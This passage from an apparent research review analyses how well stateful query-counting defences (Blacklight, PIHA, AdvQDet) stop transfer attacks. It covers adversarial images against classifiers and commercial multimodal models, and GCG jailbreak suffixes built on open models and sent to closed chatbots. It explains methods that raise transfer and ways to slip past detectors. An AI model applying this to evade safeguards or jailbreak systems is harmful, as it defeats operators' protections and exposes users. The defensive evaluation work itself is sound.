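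Feng and colleagues conclude from the original analysis that having the 2019 detector compare fewer neighbours would drastically raise its false-positive rate, so an operator can't simply make that change.

Each time the defence clears its store of past queries, the attacker gets a new allowance of undetected tries. Blacklight and QPA are both expected to do this about once a day. An attacker limited to three undetected tries a day would need 40 days to send all 118 versions of one deepfake image. Blacklight's designers estimate that waiting for resets would stretch the fastest successful query attack to about three years, and QPA's designers give an estimate of 333 days. These figures assume an attacker who needs many answers from the target, whereas one with a good surrogate may finish on the first day.

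A few unflagged queries can help an attacker even without a surrogate. Feng and colleagues ran the Square Attack against PIHA and stopped it as soon as PIHA matched a query to an earlier one. The attack succeeded before that point on 29% of CIFAR-10 images, using three queries on average. Against the 2019 detector it succeeded on 98% of images with an average of 67 queries, including about 50 used to find out how the defence worked. The remaining 17 or so are well within the 50 that one account can send unflagged. This attack succeeds with any wrong label and needs the model's scores, so it doesn't threaten a label-only service in the same way.

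Ali and colleagues found that the standard Square Attack beat AdvQDet on 4.5% of their images, each time with its first query. They attribute these successes to a limitation of the classifier, not the detector, and say that stateful defences are not designed to prevent them. The attack used no surrogate, so an attacker who has one should usually do better.

### Where the premises can fail

The first premise excludes any defence that examines each input by itself. An operator could check pictures for unnatural noise or messages for unreadable strings, and this might catch a transferred input the first time it appears. If the check catches a share c of the inputs that would have worked, success falls to τ(1 − c). Such a check is not query counting, since it would work equally well with an empty store. Chen and colleagues turned to sequences of queries partly because detecting single adversarial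 images had proved so difficult. The premise also excludes random cropping and added noise, which change the model the attacker has to fool, so τ has to be measured again with the change in place.

The second premise requires messages to be unrelated, and a jailbreak suffix can meet that condition only once per store. The first message with a new suffix has nothing to match, but a defence with a shared memory can compare the second message with the first, even if they come from different accounts. If the defence blocks a suffix after m uses, the attacker can expect at most mτ successes from it before having to build another. A published suffix may match the first time a new attacker uses it, because somebody else may already have tried it.

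It is uncertain whether current detectors would make that match. Feng and colleagues tested Blacklight on a text classifier against TextFooler, an attack that repeatedly removes or replaces words in one text and checks how the classifier responds. Blacklight reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% on 100 samples. An attack adapted to the defence then reached 78%, changing a fifth of the words on average. Both attacks used queries that were variants of a single text, so the results may not apply to different requests with a common suffix.

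The premise also requires that a transferred input resemble stored queries no more often than a harmless input does. This assumption is plausible for an ordinary photograph changed by at most ε. The assumption could fail if many attackers aim for the same wrong label and the detector's encoder represents their changes similarly.

Where φ is very high, the bound holds but is uninformative. At its looser threshold, AdvQDet flagged nearly all the harmless 80 km/h signs that Ali and colleagues tested, so τ − φ is almost certain to be negative. The detector would then flag most attackers' first submissions, but also most honest ones. Flagging an image does not necessarily prevent harm, because AdvQDet then returns the stored answer for the most similar earlier query, which may be a different sign. An attacker who wants any wrong label can therefore succeed because the image was flagged, so τ is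 not an upper limit on the attacker's success rate.

On the third premise, τ depends on both the surrogate and the target. Suya and colleagues made adversarial images on ordinary surrogates and on robust ones, which they had trained on adversarial examples, and sent them to ordinary and robust CIFAR-10 targets. The table gives the success of the hybrid attack with AutoZOOM, which was targeted for the ordinary target model and untargeted for the robust one.

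| Target | Surrogates | τ | Hybrid success | Most a one-query counter can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 63.6% | 98.2% | 34.6 points |
| Ordinary | Robust | 18.4% | 95.3% | 76.9 points |
| Robust | Ordinary | 10.1% | 65.3% | 55.2 points |
| Robust | Robust | 40.7% | 68.7% | 28.0 points |

The same counter gives the robust target about twice as much protection if the attacker picks the wrong surrogates. The attacker may be unable to tell which surrogates are right, since the target's training is usually secret. The study tried all 31 combinations of five surrogates and found none that transferred well to both targets.

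An attacker who does not know whether the target is ordinary or robust can expect a lower success rate but still poses a threat. If both kinds of target are equally likely, ordinary surrogates succeed 36.9% of the time on average and robust ones 29.6%. Ordinary surrogates are the better choice if the attacker thinks the chance of an ordinary target is above about 40%. An operator should plan for the highest τ that an attacker could plausibly reach, because testing with one poorly matched surrogate would greatly overstate the protection that query counting provides.

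The fourth premise holds for an attacker who needs only one forbidden picture to pass a filter, but some attackers need many. Those who don't care which images succeed can send a different one each time, which leaves a similarity detector with no similar queries to link. Ten successes would take about 16 images at a transfer rate τ of 63.6% and about 294 at 3.4%. At Google's 2019 price, 294 images would cost 44 cents. Only a very low cap on queries would hinder these attackers.

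Attackers who need every image in a particular set to succeed are worse off. If the outcomes are independent, five specified images all succeed only 10% of the time, even at a τ of 63.6%. Query counting protects well against these attackers because it stops them from repairing the images that failed.

Other settings punish the first failure. Suppose a success is worth G to the attacker and a failure costs L. One attempt pays on average if

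τG > (1 − τ)L

At a τ of 63.6%, an attempt is worthwhile if the loss from failure is less than about 1.75 times the gain from success. At 3.4%, the loss must be less than 3.5% of the gain. Severe penalties can therefore deter attackers whose inputs rarely transfer, but they don't change the success rate of those who try anyway, and they work only if the operator notices the failure. A failed attempt to log in with someone else's face is conspicuous, but a failed attack on an image-labelling service looks like normal use because it is just a photograph that received its correct label.

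### What the 2023 theorem covers

The bound on zero-query attacks and a theorem by Hooda and colleagues about stateful defences both involve φ, but the theorem concerns a different attacker. It assumes that a natural image x is already in the store and that the attacker sends a noisy copy, x + δ, to estimate a gradient. Each coordinate of δ is random with standard deviation β. The detector turns images into features and flags a query whose features lie within a distance t of stored ones.

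The proof links the threshold t to both kinds of flag. Assume that the feature extractor multiplies the distance between any two images by a factor between K_L and K_U, and let M be the average distance between two natural images. Two natural images less than t/K_U apart must trigger a false match. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average, then gives

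1 − φ ≤ K_U M / t, so t ≤ K_U M / (1 − φ)

The detector can catch the noisy copy only if the length of δ is at most t/K_L. Putting the two together,

detection rate ≤ P( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − φ) )

Lowering φ or increasing the noise reduces the right-hand side. A defender who wants fewer false alarms must therefore accept a lower maximum detection rate.

However, the ceiling is usually very high. In d dimensions the length of δ is close to β√d, and K_U/K_L is at least 1. The ceiling therefore stays at or above about one half until the noise is as long as the average distance between two unrelated pictures. Attack queries are normally much closer together than that. The theorem establishes the direction of the trade-off but gives little information about its size.

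Hooda and colleagues also prove a version for a toy detector that rounds every coordinate to the nearest whole number and flags exact matches. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, they obtain

detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))ᵈ (1 − φ)

The term raised to the power d in the published ceiling is the chance that the noise pushes every coordinate past 0.5. But one coordinate is enough to break the match, and the chance that the noise pushes at least one past 0.5 is 1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)ᵈ. The published ceiling is still valid, but substituting this expression for that term makes it much tighter. With 3,072 coordinates and β = 0.2, the published ceiling on the detection rate is practically 100%, while the tighter one is about φ.

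They measured this trade-off by running the feature extractors of Blacklight and PIHA on sets of up to a million images. For any given detection rate, wider noise meant more false positives, and on ImageNet both extractors did poorly once β exceeded 0.01. Wider noise also made the estimated gradients less useful, so the attacker faced a dilemma that a zero-query attacker avoids.

The theorem does not cover how often a detector catches a single submission with no related image in the store. The relevant quantity in that case is the false-positive rate, which Hooda and colleagues define as the chance that two natural images match. Their rate is per pair, whereas the φ in the bound is per query against the whole store. With n stored images, the rate per query can be up to n times the rate per pair.

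This matters for large shared stores. Ali and colleagues mention an estimate from AdvQDet for a million users with 100 queries each, or 100 million stored images. At that size, a pairwise rate of one in ten billion would guarantee a φ of no more than 1%. An operator who measures false alarms on a small store and then lets it grow may flag many more first submissions, including honest ones.

### What nobody has tested

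Ali and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet systematically evaluated stateful defences under transfer attacks. Their recommendations for future evaluations cover false alarms, the ℓ∞ distance, restarted attacks, several perturbation limits and attacks adapted to the defence, but not transfer attacks. They concentrate on query-based attacks because these are usually stronger, and they argue that a transfer attacker also needs several queries to improve the chance of success. This argument fits the 3.4% on ImageNet but describes CIFAR-10 poorly, since most of the targeted attacks on it in the 2019 study worked on the first submission.

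One partial exception is the work of Chen and colleagues, who tested transferred images on their classifier and separately tested query-based attacks on the classifier and detector together. They didn't need to test single transferred images against the detector, because it cannot flag a first query. But they also didn't examine what happens when an attacker makes several versions of one image offline and submits them.

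*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) concerns attackers who make a hosted model perform a different task by adding a specially built pattern, called an adversarial program, to its inputs. It proposes testing the defence against programs built on a surrogate model, both unchanged and refined with a few queries to the target. These attackers want to use the model many times, so the test doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who needs only one submission.

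A useful test for that attacker would be to submit finished images with the detector switched on and compare the share flagged with φ. Testers would then submit more versions made offline with different surrogates and record which submission is flagged first, because the published detection times all come from attacks whose queries are much closer together. For language models, a similar test would be to add one suffix to many unrelated requests, spread them over several accounts, and count how many are answered before the defence links them.

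## Why perturbed images fool models they were not built on

How much protection query counting can give depends on the transfer rate τ, which in turn depends on how similarly two models respond to the same small change in an image. The simplest way to compare their responses is to compare their gradients.

### One step along the surrogate's gradient

Let gₛ and gₜ be the gradients of the surrogate's loss and the target's loss at an image x. For a small alteration δ, the target's loss changes by about gₜ · δ. If δ is a step of straight-line length ε along the surrogate's gradient, this becomes

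change in the target's loss ≈ ε ‖gₜ‖ cos θ

where ‖gₜ‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. This is the ordinary straight-line approximation from calculus, applied to two models at once.

In an image with only two pixels, the target's gradient might be gₜ = (3, 4), which has length 5. If the surrogate reacts only to the first pixel, with gradient gₛ = (1, 0), the cosine between the two gradients is 0.6. A step of length 0.1 along the surrogate's gradient then raises the target's loss by 0.1 × 5 × 0.6 = 0.3, while an attacker who could see gₜ would raise it by 0.5 with a step of the same length. If the surrogate's gradient were (4, −3), the cosine would be zero and the step would have no effect on the target. With a negative cosine, the step would make the target more confident in the right answer.

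For a full-size image, let the loss be the score gap, which is the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. The gap is negative while the classifier is right, and the label changes when it passes zero. Suppose the gap for a CIFAR-10 image starts at −1 and the target's gradient, gₜ, has length 3. An attacker who changes all 3,072 coordinates by 0.05 moves the image a straight-line distance of 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.8. If that step pointed exactly along gₜ, it would raise the gap by about 8.3, roughly eight times as much as necessary. A step computed on a surrogate can therefore change the label even if its cosine with gₜ is only about 0.12.

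A perturbation that changes every coordinate by the full 0.05 follows the signs of the surrogate's gradient, not the gradient itself. The relevant cosine is therefore between the finished perturbation and gₜ.

### Why a small cosine can be enough

A cosine of 0.12 corresponds to an angle of 83 degrees, so the two directions are almost perpendicular. It seems odd that an attack could transfer between models that agree so little. But let r be the distance at which a step straight along gₜ would change the label, which is one third in the example. To first order, the attack transfers if

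cos θ > r / ‖δ‖

The perturbation limit is often many times r, because ordinary classifiers are easy to fool with full access. An attack can therefore succeed even when most of its perturbation lies in directions that don't affect the target.

A cosine of 0.12 is also far larger than chance would produce. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/√3072, or ±0.018. Random noise of the same length would therefore change the score gap by only about 0.15, far less than the required change of 1.

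The inequality also explains why a tighter perturbation limit weakens transfer attacks more than white-box ones. Reducing the limit from 16/255 to 4/255 quadruples the cosine a transfer attack needs, but a white-box attack still succeeds as long as the shorter step exceeds r. This fits the results of *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, where the same reduction cut transfer sharply but the attack still fooled its surrogate nearly every time.

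### Where the agreement comes from

Suppose two models' gradients each consist of a part they share and a part unique to that model, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. If the shared part makes up a fraction ρ of each gradient's squared length, the cosine between the gradients is exactly ρ. When ρ is 0.1, nine tenths of each gradient's squared length is unique to its model, yet the cosine is more than five times the typical chance value.

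Theories of transfer differ over what the models share. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, count at least ten main ones. One is that classifiers learn features that people cannot perceive but that correlate with the labels. Two networks trained on similar photographs would learn many of the same features, so a change that disturbs a shared feature would mislead both. Other researchers argue that models trained for the same task develop similar decision boundaries, or that adversarial directions fill large regions that partly overlap between models.

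These theories are largely compatible, since models that rely on the same features tend to have similar gradients and boundaries. But the boundary theory covers a case that comparing gradients can miss. If the target's loss is nearly flat around x, its gradient there may be mostly noise, even though a boundary it shares with the surrogate is close by. The cosine similarity between the two models' gradients would then be near zero, but the attack could still transfer.

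Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, tested the gradient account directly. They trained CIFAR-10 surrogates of five designs, saved them at intervals during training, and computed the average cosine between their gradients and those of separately trained targets on unaltered images. For every pair of surrogate and target, a higher cosine was associated with lower target accuracy on the transferred images. But they call the cosine an imperfect proxy, because in many cases it stayed high late in training even though attacks built on those late versions transferred less well than attacks built on earlier ones.

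They attribute the difference to curvature, which measures how quickly the surrogate's gradient turns as the image moves. Where curvature is high, an attacker who takes several steps soon follows bumps in the surrogate's loss that other models lack. The gradient at the starting point can't predict this. A regression on cosine and curvature explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy, but it also included a separate constant for each surrogate design, which probably accounts for some of the fit.

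Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, take a similar view of open models that match pictures with captions. More elaborate loss functions mainly raised success on the surrogate and did little for transfer. They then simplified a standard attack, partly by removing a last round of optimisation that they thought tied the result to the surrogate. The simpler attack transferred better and took about 36% as long. They attribute the better transfer to flat regions of the loss, where small differences between models matter less. However, Djilani and colleagues call the evidence on flatness conflicting.

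### What raises the transfer rate

#### Several surrogates at once

If an attacker averages the gradients of M surrogates, the shared part stays the same length while the parts peculiar to each surrogate partly cancel. Under the same assumptions as before, the cosine between the average and the target's gradient is

cos θ = ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With ρ at 0.1, one surrogate gives a cosine of 0.10 and three give 0.16. In the CIFAR-10 example, this modest improvement in direction would be enough to change the label, because the score gap would rise by 1.3 instead of 0.83, which is too little. The cosine can never exceed √ρ, or 0.32, because adding surrogates cannot reproduce the part of the gradient that is unique to the target. Real surrogates also share some flaws, so adding more should help less than the formula implies.

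In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Yuan, Mao and colleagues measured this kind of transfer on multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. They altered pictures to make commercial models describe them as different pictures. With three versions of CLIP as surrogates, the attack succeeded on 44.5% of images against GPT-5.4, 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.8% against Gemini 3 Flash. With one version, the rates were 6%, 23% and 14%. The single-surrogate figures appear to come from a smaller sample. That test also left out the largest of the three CLIP models, so the number of surrogates may not explain the whole drop.

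Transfer also depends on the choice of surrogates. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) added two surrogates trained by other methods to three earlier attacks built on CLIP models: DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, and one taken from InternVL3-1B, a small open multimodal model. All three attacks then transferred better to all six open targets, and each gained most on InternVL3-78B, a much larger model from the same family as one of the new surrogates. M-Attack's success rate on that model rose from 43.1% to 66.1%, compared with gains of 7 to 12 percentage points on the other five.

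#### Momentum and many steps

An attack that takes many small steps can average gradients over time. The shared part of the gradient points roughly the same way at each step, so its total grows in proportion to the number of steps. The parts that vary at random from step to step grow only with the square root of that number. After 100 steps, the shared part is about 100 times as long as after one step, and the random part only about 10 times.

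Momentum strengthens this averaging. The attacker keeps a running total of past gradients and follows that total instead of the latest gradient, which also helps the image escape small bumps in the surrogate's loss. Yuan and colleagues found that momentum raised average success on three commercial models from 38.0% to 60.0%. On Gemini 3 Flash, success rose from 25% to 55%.

Momentum cannot remove the effect of a surrogate's flaw if it pushes the gradient in the same direction at every step, because that effect accumulates just like the part of the gradient the models share. This may be why running an attack longer does not always help, as Suya and colleagues found with one robust target.

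#### Random transformations

An attacker can also average gradients over several copies of the image with alterations such as different brightness or colour balance, looking for one perturbation that works on all of them. This disfavours perturbations that depend on exact pixel values. The alterations may also resemble differences in how models preprocess images.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 image pairs and six commercial models in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Random changes to brightness and colour raised the average attack success rate from 67.5% to 85.5%. An older method, which blends other pictures into the copies, reached 81.8% with the same number of copies, so most of the gain does not depend on the new choice of transformations. The success rate rose most on GPT-5.4,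 from 50% to 81%. On Claude Opus 4.8, which was already easy to fool, it rose from 79% to 92%.

Yuan and colleagues tried to remove the surrogate's peculiarities directly. Citing earlier work, they assumed that these peculiarities lie mostly in the fine-grained part of the gradient, so they used a filter to weaken that part before each step. The filter raised the success rate from 39.0% to 44.5% on GPT-5.4 and from 72.7% to 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 53.1% to 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash.

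#### Less-trained surrogates

A less accurate surrogate can produce a more effective transfer attack. Miller and Vosoughi found this on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. They tested five target classifiers, each at least 94% accurate on unaltered images. Accuracy fell to between 15.6% and 26.6% when the attacker used a fully trained surrogate. It fell to between 2.2% and 5.6% with a version of the same surrogate from earlier in its training, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

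The best stopping point was chosen using results on the target models, which a zero-query attacker would not have. For all but one of the attacks, though, the same point worked best for every target, so an attacker could find it by testing on other models without querying the real target.

One proposed explanation is that a surrogate first learns patterns common to many models and only later develops a more complicated loss surface of its own. The results with momentum support this. Momentum helped more where curvature was higher (average correlation 0.86), and it made almost no difference on the less-trained surrogate, whose loss was smooth.

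Less-trained surrogates do not always produce stronger transfer attacks. On ImageNet, attacks built on a less-trained DenseNet121 reduced one target's accuracy to 5.3%, compared with 17.1% for the fully trained version, but a less-trained MobileNetV2 performed about the same as a fully trained one. MobileNetV2 was also the only design whose curvature did not dip part-way through training. The effect also disappeared when both the surrogate and the target were trained on adversarial examples (robust training).

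A less-trained surrogate of another design can fool the target more often than a fully trained surrogate with the target's own design and training procedure, which testers had often assumed was the worst case. This matters for anyone who measures τ to decide how far to rely on a query counter.

### Surrogates trained like the target

Djilani and colleagues published the most direct test of matched training in December 2024. They used ImageNet photographs and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, a quarter of the limit in many transfer studies. The attacks were untargeted, and each counted as successful only if it changed the model's prediction, so the target's existing errors did not inflate the success rates.

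One study began by testing 13 black-box attacks, nine of them pure transfer attacks, on 5,000 photographs. The targets were two ResNet50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with robust training. LGV, a transfer attack that averages over variations of its surrogate, fooled the ordinary network on 90.1% of images. LGV's surrogate was also an ordinary network from the same broad family, which probably helped.

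The transfer attacks succeeded on only 1.0% to 2.9% of images against the robust ResNet50, and on no more than 1.2% against four larger and more robust networks. In a separate test, running five times as many steps offline raised success against the robust ResNet50 by at most about three percentage points.

The Square Attack, which needs no surrogate, succeeded on about 16% of images against the robust ResNet50. At these low transfer rates, a perfect one-query counter could remove roughly 13 of those 16 percentage points. The benefit may be smaller against an attacker who downloads a robust surrogate, because the transfer attacks in this comparison used ordinary ones.

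Djilani and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks with a robust surrogate. For the attacks that use a single surrogate, they kept the same network design. The table shows the results for GHOST, a transfer attack that varies the internal connections of its surrogate. Swin-L is one of the large robust networks.

| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
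| Robust Swin-L | 0.5% | 8.2% |

The right surrogate raises τ on Swin-L about fifteenfold. The Square Attack succeeded on 8.7% of images against that network, so the better surrogate reduces the query counter's benefit against these two attacks from about eight percentage points to half a point. The counter would provide a larger benefit against a stronger query-based or hybrid attack. The choice of surrogate matters just as much on the ordinary target, where robust surrogates lowered success by an average of 35 points across the attacks tested.

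LGV did not benefit from matching, possibly because it trains the surrogate further before using it, which may weaken the surrogate's robustness. The general pattern still agrees with the earlier hybrid results on CIFAR-10.

It also favours explanations based on shared features over the simpler idea that learning the same task makes models alike. All these networks learned to label the same photographs, but transfer seems to depend on which features they use, and robust training changes those. A defence that blends a robust network with an ordinary one provides further evidence. It ranked second against white-box attacks among the models on a public leaderboard, yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled simpler defences. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its ordinary half shares weaknesses with ordinary surrogates.

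Djilani and colleagues argue that researchers developed many theories of transfer using simple attacks, large perturbations and weak targets. Their own results show that a high transfer rate against undefended models is weak evidence that an attack will transfer to robust ones, though they do not refute the theories.

### Closed multimodal models in 2026

The attacks on commercial multimodal models are harder in one respect. These models write free text, so there is no fixed list of wrong labels, and the attacker wants one particular wrong description. For example, the model might have to describe a train when shown a photograph of a dog.

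Most multimodal models begin with an image encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers, one for the whole image and one for each small patch. The attacker chooses a source image and a target image, then perturbs the source until the surrogate models encode it much as they encode the target. If the commercial model's encoder relies on similar features, it should also encode the perturbed source much like the target. This is an inference, because the companies do not publish the details of their encoders.

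The studies by Yuan et al., Wang et al. and Jia et al. use almost the same test. Each uses 1,000 pairs of source and target images and limits the perturbation to an ℓ∞ norm of 16/255. Yuan et al. use three CLIP surrogates, and the other two studies add DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B. The commercial model writes a short caption for the altered image and another for the target image, and a different language model rates the captions' similarity from 0 to 1. The attack normally counts as successful if the score reaches about 0.5.

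In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported success rates of 60.8% on GPT-5.4, 70.2% on Gemini 3.1 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Building each image took less than two minutes on one data-centre GPU. Their method first imitates a coarse version of the target picture, then adds detail. It also matches the surrogates' intermediate layers, and this matching contributed most to its success in their tests.

Jia and colleagues group similar patches and match the groups between pictures. In August 2026 they tested their attack and the two strongest earlier ones on five newer models, with these results:

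| Target | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | Attack by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

At the average success rate of 66.7%, a perfect one-query counter could remove at most a third of the attacks. The success rate depends heavily on the choice of attack, especially against the GPT models, where the newest method roughly doubled it. On six slightly older commercial models, average rates ranged from 0.1% for the weakest attack to 75.0% for the strongest. An operator who had measured τ with an old attack would have concluded that transfer posed little risk.

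The weak attacks also test the scoring. If the judge often gave high scores to unrelated captions, these attacks would have appeared to succeed far more than 0.1% of the time, so chance agreement seems rare on the commercial models.

Some results were consistent across the three groups. For example, M-Attack-v2 succeeded against GPT-5.4 on 37.9% of images in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, 36.9% in those by Wang and colleagues, and 38.3% in those by Jia and colleagues. The set-ups were not identical, but these rates differ by less than the sampling error, which is about three percentage points for 1,000 images.

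Some of the results may not be strictly zero-query. No commercial model's answers influenced any individual image, but Jia and colleagues chose several settings of their attack by comparing results on the six older commercial models. An attacker who had never queried those models could not have done this. They did not use the five newer models to choose settings, so the 66.7% is a cleaner estimate of zero-query transfer than the 75.0%. Part of the difference between the two figures may also come from changes in the models.

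Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. The attack by Jia and colleagues succeeded less often on Claude Opus 5 (75.6% of images) than on Claude Opus 4.8 (82.2%), but more often on Gemini 3.7 Flash (81.2%) than on Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%). Reasoning before answering also made little difference. Yuan and colleagues tested versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash that reason first, and success rates changed by less than three percentage points on each. They suggest that the attack corrupts the model's encoding of the image, so later reasoning has no correct version to work from.

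Ordinary image processing removes only part of the effect. On 100 pairs and the six older commercial models, JPEG compression lowered the average success rate of the attack by Jia and colleagues from 85.5% to 80.3%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5%. The perturbation must therefore contain more than the fine detail that such processing destroys.

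The attack works poorly on some pictures. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the target picture contained dense text and the source had strong black-and-white patterns. Text has no simple overall layout to imitate, and small changes do not easily override the source's patterns.

### What counts as a successful misdescription

All these rates depend on the similarity score the researchers count as a success. On the scale used by Wang and colleagues, a score between 0.5 and 0.7 means the captions have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. From 0.7 to 0.8 the core meaning matches, and from 0.8 to 0.9 the descriptions are closely related. The table gives their success rates at five thresholds.

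| Minimum similarity | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 70.2% | 76.5% |
| 0.6 | 40.8% | 50.5% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 31.8% | 41.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 17.7% | 25.5% | 30.7% |
| 0.9 | 3.0% | 7.9% | 9.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the attack's success rate on GPT-5.4 almost in half, and at 0.9 the attack hardly ever succeeds. The 0.9 threshold probably understates the attack's strength, since two accurate captions of the same photograph may sometimes score below 0.9.

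The steep drop between 0.5 and 0.6 also means that small differences in the rules matter. Wang and colleagues require a score above 0.5, while Jia and colleagues also accept a score of exactly 0.5. If the judge tends to give round numbers, this difference alone could add several points to a success rate.

The right threshold depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a picture of a weapon to pass as food may need only the general subject to change, so the rates at 0.5 are relevant. Getting a model to report a specific scene in detail requires a much closer match, and a single blind submission will usually fail. A query counter is more useful in that case, provided that further queries would let the attacker improve the image.

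Every row of the table represents a harder task than making the model give just any wrong description. A caption that describes neither the source nor the target picture counts as a failed attack, even though the model has misdescribed the image.

These attacks make a model misdescribe an image, whereas images optimised for jailbreaking are meant to make it produce content it would otherwise refuse to produce. A model might mistake a dog for a train in three cases out of four and still refuse every harmful request, so the rates in these tables do not measure jailbreak success.

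## Optimised jailbreak suffixes from open models against closed ones

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. An attacker can try to get round this by adding a jailbreak suffix, usually an unreadable string, to such a request. If the attacker builds the suffix on open models and sends it to a closed one in a single message, there is only one query to count, as with a single altered image. Text attacks need no perturbation limit, because the attacker is the one reading the answer and doesn't have to hide the suffix from another reader. But it is harder to judge whether a jailbreak has succeeded than whether an image has been mislabelled.

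### What the search minimises

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the method that most later work builds on, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After a dangerous request, the likeliest continuation is normally a refusal. GCG searches for a suffix s that makes a compliant opening t likely instead. For a request q, the loss is

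−log p(t | q, s)

where p is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in t, each given everything before it. The opening agrees to help and restates the request. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, a reply that begins this way will often continue with the forbidden content.

Zou and colleagues chose this goal as a compromise. Aiming for one complete answer would ignore other answers that serve the attacker equally well, and would tie the suffix to a single request. Aiming only for an agreeable first word would let the suffix succeed by changing the subject. Even the full opening doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models that produce it and then refuse or continue with something harmless. The paper's own attack adds penalties for both outcomes.

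Searching for a suffix is difficult because tokens are discrete. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but can only replace a token with a different one. A suffix of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take about 10⁴⁵ forms. Even changing one token at a time leaves about 320,000 options at each step, and checking an option exactly means running the model on it.

GCG uses the gradient to narrow these options down. To the model, each token is a list of numbers called an embedding. If e is the embedding of the current token and e′ that of a possible replacement, the swap changes the loss by about

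∇L · (e′ − e)

This is the same straight-line approximation that image attacks use, but it is reliable only for small steps, and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on a sample of them, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process. The exact check seems to matter a great deal. When Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, produce 100 specific strings, GCG succeeded on 88, while two earlier methods that treat the choice of tokens as a continuous problem succeeded on none.

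### Why several requests and several models

To make a suffix work more widely, the attacker adds up the losses for several requests j and several open models m, and looks for a single suffix that lowers the total:

minimise over s: Σⱼ Σₘ −log pₘ(tⱼ | qⱼ, s)

A suffix optimised for one request may depend on that request's wording, and one optimised on one model may depend on that model's peculiarities. Neither kind of suffix does much to lower the total loss over several requests and models. Averaging gradients over several image classifiers works in the same way, because the part the gradients share adds up and the part peculiar to each classifier partly cancels.

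Transfer between requests works well on the models used for the search. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix over 25 requests and tried it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Transfer to other models is much less certain, because the summed loss covers only the models used in the search. The attacker has to hope the closed model shares whatever weakness the open ones have in common.

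### The 2023 rates on commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues tested this on five commercial models with 388 requests that they hadn't used for optimisation. They built two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on both Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chatbot. The table gives the share of requests for which they counted the attack as successful.

| What the attacker sends | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
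|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The request and a plain instruction to begin agreeably | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| The suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined end to end | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
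| Any of these four suffixes, tried in turn | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's best-known figures come from the last row or slightly different versions of it. The text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in one place, and "up to 84%" for the two models in another. These rates overstate the transfer rate τ because an attacker may need four submissions to reach them. The third row also overstates τ, because choosing the better suffix for each target requires answers from that target.

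The fourth and fifth rows come closest to τ, since each uses one finished suffix, but the attacker would still have to guess which suffix to send. Joining the suffixes raised success on GPT-3.5 by 32 percentage points but cut it by more than half on PaLM-2, and GPT-4 often replied to the longer message with a question about its meaning.

PaLM-2's 36.1% success rate for the fourth row's suffix needs a further correction. The model's answers varied from run to run, so Zou and colleagues generated eight replies to each message and counted a success if any of them complied. If every request had the same chance p of success on each reply, solving 1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 36.1% would give a p of about 5.4%. If some requests were easier than others, the average chance would be higher. The success rate for a single reply was therefore between 5.4% and 36.1%.

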